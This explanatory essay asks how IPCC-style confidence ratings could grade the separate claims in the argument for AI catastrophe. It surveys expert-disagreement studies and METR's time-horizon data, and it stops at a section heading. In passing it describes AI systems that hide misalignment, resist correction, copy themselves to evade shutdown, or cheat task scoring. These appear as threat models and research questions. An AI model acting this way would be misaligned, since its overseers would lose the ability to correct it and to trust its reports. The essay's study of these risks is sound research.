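# Rating the separate claims in the argument for AI catastrophe instead of its overall probability

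## What a confidence rating is and which argument it would be applied to

Scientific panels that advise governments often grade their findings so that readers can tell well-supported results from tentative ones. The best-known grades come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. The IPCC grades many separate statements, on sea level, glaciers, storms and other topics, rather than giving one grade to climate change as a whole, and a single paragraph can contain very different grades.

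Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity, and others think this is far-fetched. People on both sides often state their view as a single probability of disaster, which combines several narrower claims. Some of these claims concern things that researchers can measure this year, and others concern systems that nobody has built. Grading the claims separately might be more informative, depending on what a grade means. The IPCC gives the word "confidence" a narrower sense than it has in ordinary speech.

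### The two scales

The rules go back to a meeting in California in July 2010, where the IPCC's three working groups (on physical science, impacts, and cutting emissions) tried to agree on a common language. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale for confidence, which uses only words, and a scale for likelihood, which is a probability given in numbers or in words with fixed numerical ranges.

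A confidence rating is a verbal grade, from very low to very high, for how well the available science supports a finding. It depends on the evidence and on agreement among experts in the field. Authors rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust" based on its type (such as theory, data, models or expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. Consistency alone is not enough, because ten poor studies can all reach the same result.

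Three grades of evidence and three of agreement make a grid of nine squares. Mastrandrea and colleagues do not let authors assign a rating from every square:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |
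| **Low agreement** | The two summary terms only | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |

When authors can't give a confidence rating, they give only the summary terms for evidence and agreement. The physical-science part of the sixth assessment report, published in 2021, followed the same rules. Its *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, reports "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that humans have influenced the loss of ice from Antarctica, and gives no confidence level.

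Confidence rises as the evidence becomes more robust and agreement increases, but no formula sets the level. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow different levels for the same combination of evidence and agreement. A rating is therefore a judgement, and to let readers inspect it, they require a "traceable account", a passage in which the chapter's authors explain how they weighed the evidence and agreement.

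The likelihood scale looks more familiar:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and their boundaries are deliberately imprecise. The middle term, "about as likely as not", means that the chance is between roughly one third and two thirds. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid authors to use it to mean that they do not know the chance.

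### How an author team reaches a rating

Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the group discusses a grade, because groups tend to converge on a view, become overconfident in it, and cling to the values in earlier reports. They also warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete understanding of how a system works or from competing accounts of it.

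The team then judges the evidence and the agreement, and decides whether together they support a confidence level. If the processes behind a quantity are poorly known, or nobody can measure it, the team should not assign a confidence level, and should instead give the summary terms for evidence and agreement and explain which factors matter. If the team can tell the direction of a change but not its size, or can give an order of magnitude, it assigns confidence when possible. If it can defend a numerical range, it may give that range a likelihood.

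Teams therefore assign a likelihood last, and only when they have some basis for a number, such as statistics, model runs or a formal survey of experts. They normally also need high or very high confidence in the finding, in which case they can state the likelihood alone and readers are supposed to infer the confidence. Teams sometimes assign a likelihood to a finding in which they have less confidence, and then they must state both.

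Where the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact, without qualifiers. The best-known example is the sentence by Allan and colleagues that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Government delegates approve the summary line by line, and at the 2021 session Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to "unequivocally", according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the history of the IPCC's scales. A co-chair answered that this was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. The delegates kept the word but replaced the draft's "climate system" with the atmosphere, ocean and land.

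Mastrandrea and colleagues also want authors to evaluate and report the certainty of each finding separately when one depends on another, which is important for any argument with several steps. For example, engineers may know very well what a two-metre rise in the sea would do to a port but know much less about whether the sea will rise that far. A single grade for "the port will flood" would hide this difference. The guidance particularly recommends separate ratings where the consequence would be grave and its link to the cause is well understood, even if the cause itself is doubtful.

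### One climate finding on both scales

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Allan and colleagues put its very likely range at 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper. "Very likely" means there is about a 90% chance that the true value lies inside the range, which leaves about 10% for the two sides together. The confidence ratings describe how good the grounds are for placing each end of the range where it is, and the grounds are better for the lower end. A planner who worries about the worst case would want to know this, and couldn't learn it from the probability alone.

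The fifth assessment report, from 2013, contains a combination that at first looks contradictory. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, quotes its authors as calling a sensitivity above 6°C "very unlikely", with medium confidence. The probability is low, at most 10%, and the support for that low probability is middling. So the two scales can move independently. (Philosophers still argue over what a confidence level means when it sits on top of a probability.)

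The 2013 report gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and the 2021 report gave one of 2.5°C to 4°C, both with high confidence. The range halved while the labels "likely" and "high confidence" stayed the same. A grade applies to a claim as worded, so a vague claim can earn the same grade as a precise one on much less evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues recognize this danger and ask for findings general enough to fit the evidence but not so general that they become meaningless.

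### Low confidence is not low probability

A claim and its denial can both deserve low confidence ratings when there is little evidence for either. Their probabilities, however, must add up to one, so someone who gives a claim a 10% chance of being true has to give its denial 90%.

Tropical cyclones show how this happens. Allan and colleagues have low confidence in long-term trends in how often cyclones of all strengths occur. They give no reason for the rating, but in the next sentence, on the heavy rain that cyclones bring, they mention that data limits make it harder to detect past trends worldwide. A reader who took the low rating as a finding that the number of cyclones held steady would be mistaken. In the same paragraph, they judge it likely that the share of cyclones in the strongest categories has grown over four decades.

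*Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, makes the general point that low confidence in a finding does not necessarily mean high confidence in the opposite. It adds that low confidence does not express distrust, and that the finding is still the best conclusion on present knowledge. These two remarks are slightly at odds, since a claim and its denial cannot both be the best conclusion. The second is probably about the version of the claim that a team chooses to print. A low-confidence finding can therefore lean one way, and a reader has to check the wording and the traceable account to see whether it does.

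Until 2010, the IPCC did not clearly separate confidence from probability. The guidance for its fourth report defined the confidence levels numerically. In 2010, a review by the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) records that the IPCC then kept the five words for confidence levels but dropped the numbers, so that nobody would mistake a confidence level for a probability.

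If nobody has yet been able to test the AI systems in question, a panel might have low confidence both in the statement that they will one day escape human control and in the statement that they will stay under control. It would be easy to mistake low confidence in the first statement for a judgment that the second is probably true.

The IPCC concedes that its framework has no way of marking a finding as deeply uncertain, which could matter here. It uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system basically works, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. Authors can assign low confidence to such findings, but that grade also covers ordinary questions that a few more years of measurement would settle.

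### The argument for AI catastrophe

The argument runs roughly as follows. Companies are building AI systems whose abilities are growing quickly, and if the growth continues, these systems may match or surpass skilled people at most intellectual work. A system with expert knowledge can share it with anyone who asks, including an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon. Developers train a system on examples and rewards rather than writing its aims line by line, so it may end up pursuing something other than what they intended. In a weak system this is a nuisance they can correct, but a system more capable than its overseers might hide the problem or resist correction, and people might then be unable to stop it.

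Four narrower statements do most of the work in this argument. They are its component claims:

1. AI capabilities are growing fast.
2. AI gives people hazardous knowledge that they lacked.
3. Current models are misaligned, which means that they act against the intentions of their developers or users because of what training led them to pursue, and not because they lack ability.
4. Future systems may not be controllable.

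The first three claims are about existing systems, which researchers can test. The fourth is about systems that do not exist yet, and it contains the word "may", which makes it easier to defend but less useful.

People need a shared definition of "catastrophe" so that they all rate the same thing. Here it means an event, brought about through AI, that kills at least a tenth of humanity or permanently takes from people the power to decide their own future. Human extinction counts, but mass unemployment and a cyberattack that blacks out a country for a week do not. The one-tenth threshold is stipulated, and a different one would work if everyone used it.

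A route is a chain of component claims that, if all true, ends in catastrophe. In the misuse route, people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, for instance by making a weapon they could not have made without AI. In the loss-of-control route, AI systems act outside anyone's control, people cannot regain control or can do so only with great effort or sacrifice, and the systems' actions cause a catastrophe. Fast growth in capabilities contributes to both routes. The claim about hazardous knowledge belongs mainly to the misuse route, and the claims about misalignment and control belong to the loss-of-control route. Both routes need further claims to be complete. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, splits the loss-of-control route into a longer series of premises.

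The routes lead to an overall verdict on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, expressed as a rating or a probability. A panel that wanted to treat this argument as the IPCC treats climate science would have to decide which statements, from the growth of capabilities to the verdict itself, have enough evidence and agreement behind them to be rated. If only some do, the panel would also have to decide what their ratings imply for the conclusion.

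## Why narrower claims may be easier to rate than the risk of catastrophe

The case for rating the component claims, and leaving the overall verdict unrated, has three premises:

1. A confidence rating describes how good the evidence for a statement is and how far experts agree on it.
2. Researchers have evidence that bears directly on some of the component claims.
3. Beyond the evidence for those claims, there is little evidence for the conclusion that AI will cause a catastrophe.

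If all three are true, a panel tells its readers more by rating the separate claims, because a single rating of the conclusion would not show which steps are guesses.

Few people would deny that researchers can test today's AI systems. Most of the disagreement is over whether the argument's conclusion has evidence of its own, as some conclusions do. For example, a clinical trial can show that a drug prevents deaths even if nobody understands how it works in the body, so doctors can be confident that it works without rating each biological step. Nobody can run such a trial for AI catastrophe. Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that little empirical evidence bears on the question, so experts often give their best guesses. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused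 so far wouldn't help much either. The count would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe present systems, not the future ones that people fear.

The remaining source is expert judgement. It counts as evidence under the IPCC's guidance, so a panel could not ignore the many published probabilities of catastrophe and would have to decide how much weight to give them.

### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

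In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe should have very little weight in policy. They say that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason, and that a number alone is not a reason. A forecaster can support a number with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement and a good track record, but they think that all of these fail for AI catastrophe.

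Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past cases. The estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which group they compare the driver with, which is good enough for their purposes. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. No one can tell from these comparisons whether companies will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

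A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. The unknowns about AI concern technical progress and politics, for which no comparable theory exists.

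On judgement, Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster" (someone with an unusually accurate record) gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero, even though the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

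Track records can't settle who is right about the risk of catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly overstates very rare dangers. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecasters differ on only about 1% of events, and their average scores are nearly the same. With a floor of ε (here 0.01), the gap in average score is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier score, the two usual ways to grade forecasts. Luck makes individual scores vary much more, with a variance of about 0.1. Being confident that the better forecaster will come out ahead therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic rule, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion)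 under the Brier score. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer, but skill at predicting rare floods or coups might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. The size of the error matters because, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development. Nobody can tell whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%.

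They find that these forecasts lack a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion, which are close to what the IPCC means by evidence and agreement. A panel that accepted their case would probably report "limited evidence, low agreement" for the catastrophe claim and give no confidence level, leaving open whether the risk is large or small.

This last point is also the basis of a good reply, made by a reader in a comment under the essay, that uncertainty weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own position too. They say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. Their answer is that those who want to limit people's freedom must justify their numbers. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks governments should err on the side of caution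 will reject it.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, goes further and defends the probabilities themselves. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* argues that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. A government that does nothing is behaving as though the risk were small, so a rough number might be better than an unstated one. This seems right, but a number that is useful to a government can still lack the evidence that a scientific panel needs for a rating.

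### Five tests for a claim that a panel can rate

The dispute over probabilities suggests some general tests, which are easiest to understand when applied to two contrasting claims. The first is that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The second is that the longest time horizon of any AI model on software tasks at least quadrupled between the start of 2024 and the start of 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, which here is 50%.

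Panel members have to know what would make a statement true, and this may be clearer for a narrower claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" loosely, often as synonyms. The choice of definition changes the answers people give. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median member of its sceptic group gave a 0.12% chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100, but a 1% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period.

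Specifying a death toll makes "catastrophe" less vague, but "cause" is vague too. If two armies use AI to choose targets and a tenth of humanity dies in the war, people could argue for years about whether AI caused the deaths. The time-horizon claim is also vague until someone specifies the tasks and the people who set the human times, but a panel can specify both in a sentence.

Narrower claims can be easier to check independently. Most estimates of the chance of catastrophe come from people who have read the same arguments and one another's numbers, so a hundred estimates may reflect only a few independent opinions. A second laboratory can test the time-horizon claim by writing its own tasks, hiring its own programmers to time them, and seeing whether it gets a similar result.

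**Observation or forecast.** The time-horizon claim is about the past, whereas the catastrophe claim is a forecast for the rest of the century. Many of the IPCC's forecasts receive high ratings, but they rest on physical models that scientists have checked against observations. Little is known about how accurate forecasts based on judgement alone are over such long periods. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on such forecasts concerns political questions that resolve within two years. In one large forecasting project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Over 25 years, experts still beat simple extrapolation on some types of question but were much less accurate than over short periods.

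A forecast of catastrophe is partly a forecast of what people will do about the danger. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid. If astronomers were sure that engineers would deflect it, they could put the chance of disaster near zero, but the asteroid would still need deflecting. Astronomers can avoid this confusion by estimating the risk if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because people build the systems and companies try to make their products controllable anyway. This difficulty affected the forecasters whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied in the spring of 2023. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of these gave the reaction of policymakers and the public as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%. A narrower claim about the length of task that models could complete in 2024 doesn't depend on anyone's reaction,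 although developers who know which test a panel will use may train their models to do well on it.

**Agreement about the same statement.** Experts who sign the same report may not agree on any particular sentence in it. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a United Nations body, describes the contents as a broad consensus but says no member is expected to endorse every point. The UN (2026) has announced a comprehensive report for 2027. To rate agreement on each finding, the panel would have to ask its members about each one. Even then, broad wording can hide disagreement, as a survey described below shows. This is less likely with a claim about the length of tasks.

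These tests are matters of degree, and a claim doesn't pass them just by being narrow. "The first AI system to surpass the best human scientists will resist being switched off" is much narrower than the catastrophe claim, but it is still a forecast about a machine that nobody has examined. The component claim that future systems may not be controllable is hard to rate for the same reason.

### Two objections about the choice of claims

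A panel might choose claims because they are easy to rate, and so report well-supported findings about test scores while leaving out the questions that determine whether anyone is in danger. To guard against this, the panel can take its list of claims from the argument before looking at the evidence, and print every claim, including those it can't rate. Readers can then see from the blank entries where the argument lacks support. The panel still has to decide what the argument is, though, and people on different sides would draw up different lists. Rosenberg and colleagues dealt with this by having both sides help propose the questions. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

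A narrow claim can also be nearly certain and have no bearing on catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept forecasts of AI milestones in principle, give an example from Metaculus, where more than 1,300 forecasters put a combined 96% on "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity more narrowly than the name suggests, by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think it means little for policy.

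The remedy is to ask how much each claim would change someone's view of the conclusion. Rosenberg and colleagues call their measure of this the value of information. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI systems will copy themselves and avoid being shut down. If they do, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. If they don't, she will lower it to 15.7%. (These figures are consistent, since 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is about 20%.) The question is informative for Alice because both answers are reasonably likely and either would change her estimate. A question has no value of information for her if she already knows the answer or if the answer wouldn't change her estimate.

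Small changes in wording can determine whether a question is informative. Both camps in the study thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown whatever their final goals, which is known as instrumental convergence. Yet when the researchers asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of it by 2030, the median member of each camp said the answer would not change their view. One participant thought such examples would be too easy to produce, and another said everything depended on who was judging. The researchers also asked whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory, and this question was among the best in the study.

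### Whether agreement on the parts would settle the dispute

A more serious worry is that experts could agree on every rated claim and still disagree as much as before about the risk of catastrophe. Three studies give some idea of how true this is.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, many of them authors at a leading conference, and received 111 replies. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings for four of them were:

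| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AI better at science than the best scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

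Academics, people in industry and safety researchers all lean towards expecting self-preservation drives, and their averages are close. But academics and people in industry also lean towards thinking that the risks are overstated, which safety researchers firmly reject. The groups therefore roughly agree on one premise of the argument but not on its conclusion. They differ much more over whether people could simply turn a misbehaving system off, which may explain part of their disagreement about the risks.

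Across the whole sample, Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that it could be switched off and that the risks were overstated. People who expected AI to have self-preservation drives tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Views on the separate claims are therefore connected to views on the overall risk, though the survey can't show which influences the other.

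The same survey also gives an example of broad wording. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both, which the 77% figure alone would not show. The survey is limited because nine in ten of those contacted didn't reply, and it included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

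*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) takes a different approach, breaking arguments about AI into their premises. The researchers used several language models to extract arguments from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme popular with technologists, and to split each argument into five types of premise: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and values. For existential risk, they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and found a direct contradiction in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers resolved the others.

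Causal beliefs accounted for 40.1% of these root disagreements and forecasts for 25.7%. Claims about current facts made up 38.6% of the premises in the arguments but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

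Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and people don't always give their real reasons in interviews. But if the pattern holds more widely, a panel that rated only claims about existing systems would not address most of the disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gap near-term evidence could close. In April and May 2023, they ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI. The researchers had recruited the worried group largely through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls,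 and by the end each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' fell from 25% to 20%. However, the groups almost agreed on a major premise. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

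One of the best short-term questions for bringing the camps together was whether an evaluator would find that models could copy themselves and evade deactivation. The researchers paired each sceptic with each worried participant and estimated how far the answer would narrow the gap between them. For the median pair, they expected the gap to shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

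That figure is small partly because the sceptics started with such low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% accounts for the whole 0.1%. The figure is also for a single question. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond if several alarming things happened together, so a set of well-chosen claims might close more of the gap than any one of them. The researchers also chose the participants for their strong disagreement, so a typical group of experts might revise their estimates more.

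This kind of stubbornness is common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on 29 scholars from 13 completed collaborations. When asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers the study classed as "complicated".

The objection is therefore largely correct about people who have already taken sides. On this evidence, the claims that are easiest to rate are often the ones the camps dispute least, and the decisive disagreements are about how future systems will behave and how people will cope with them. Ratings could be more useful to someone who hasn't taken a side. They may not know that many sceptics also expect very powerful AI this century, and could spend a long time arguing about whether AI is progressing when the harder question is whether people will be able to control it.

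## Rating the claim that AI capabilities are growing fast

"AI capabilities are growing fast" can mean that the best models do better on tests than they used to, that they are improving at a particular speed, or that they will keep improving until they are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. These meanings are easy to confuse, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The table gives each meaning a more exact wording. No panel has issued these ratings, which only illustrate how the IPCC's rules might apply.

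| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best AI models complete much longer software tasks than the best models of early 2024 did | Robust | High | Very high |
| Since 2024, the length of those tasks has doubled about every four months | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| By the end of 2030, AI will be better at AI research than the best human researchers | Medium | Low | Low |

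The argument for catastrophe depends on the forecast in the last row, or on one like it. A model that can do a morning of a programmer's work doesn't threaten human control just because last year's model could do only ten minutes of it. The loss-of-control route requires systems that match or surpass skilled people at most intellectual work, though the misuse route may require less. AI research is a natural threshold, because systems that did it better than people could speed up progress in everything else. A reader who saw "very high confidence" beside "AI capabilities are growing fast" could easily apply that grade to this forecast, for which it isn't justified.

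### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can score automatically. For most of them, it has paid skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they could, and it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time *t*. Such a curve has the form

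P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

where *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The chance of success is 50% where a = b·log t, so the 50% time horizon is e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). If success falls off only gradually as tasks get longer, *b* is small and the two horizons are far apart.

A time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies widely among tasks near its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

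The people METR pays are also new to each task, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring instead of doing the task, so a model's time horizon depends partly on how they treat those runs.

### The evidence that performance has risen

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 3.6 minutes for the late-2023 version of GPT-4 (interval 1.6 to 7.5 minutes) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (interval 170 to 729 minutes), which Anthropic released two years later. The horizon rose roughly ninetyfold between the two models, and the rise is still more than twentyfold if measured from the top of the first interval to the bottom of the second. A correction by METR in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth, which makes little difference to this comparison.

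Other measurements also show AI capabilities growing. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The writer Ramez Naam, who criticises forecasts based on such numbers, accepts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the index has risen steadily for years. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended METR's time-horizon method to fields such as self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential growth there, though from different starting levels and with weaker data.

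These results all come from tests, but AI agents have also improved at ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often agents complete research tasks inside the company without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Expert agreement is also high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which over 100 experts helped prepare, states that capabilities have continued to improve, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation. It adds that leading systems still fail at some seemingly simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture. When the UN presented its own 40-member panel's report in July 2026, it warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in capabilities,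 which assumes that the growth is real.

Nathan Witkin, one of METR's harshest critics, argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and the human times come from a very small and biased sample, so we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. He may be right about that, but a biased sample of programmers could not produce a ninetyfold rise by itself, so his objections bear more on what the rise means than on whether it happened.

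### How fast the time horizon is growing

METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and on the set of tasks:

| Models released | Older set (170 tasks) | Newer set (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(In the top row, METR used results from the older set for models released before 2023.) The range greatly affects extrapolations. A horizon that doubles every 196 days, or about seven months, grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold.

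Changing the tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. On the newer set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the newer tasks are better overall but have a slightly different spread of difficulty. No one can say which set is right, because no one has defined the full population of software tasks that a fair sample should represent.

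The evidence is particularly weak for long tasks, because METR measured human times for only five of the newer set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If METR overestimates the times for long tasks by a larger factor than for short ones, growth will look faster than it is. Overestimating all the times by the same factor would not change the doubling time.

The best models can also now do nearly all of METR's tasks, which makes their limits hard to measure. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Lee points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.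 Its figure for that model is only "at least 16 hours", which can't show whether the trend continued.

A different problem is that the time a task takes humans doesn't track its difficulty for AI evenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and finds that difficulty hardly increases between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easy stretch in 2024, so some of the rapid growth since then may come from using human time as the scale. The scale can't explain all of it, because growth stayed fast after that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling time of a little under four months.

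The Epoch index offers a rough check on this rate. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the index. If the rule also holds for that version, this means three doublings a year, or one every four months. The agreement is encouraging, but the check is not fully independent, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested and both measures rely mostly on well-defined tasks with checkable answers.

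Growth may have sped up again since late 2025, but this is less certain. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November 2026. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that they estimated the yearly gain on Anthropic's index had risen from about 15 points to about 29 since October 2025, or 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This ratio ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. The researchers guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

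Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that progress is accelerating but concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. A panel under the IPCC's rules would have to give a traceable account of its rating, which it couldn't do with redacted evidence.

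Medium confidence therefore seems fair for the claim that the horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024. The claim that it has doubled faster than every seven months since 2023 would deserve a higher grade, and the claim that it doubles every 89 days a lower one.

### Whether the growth will continue to a level that matters

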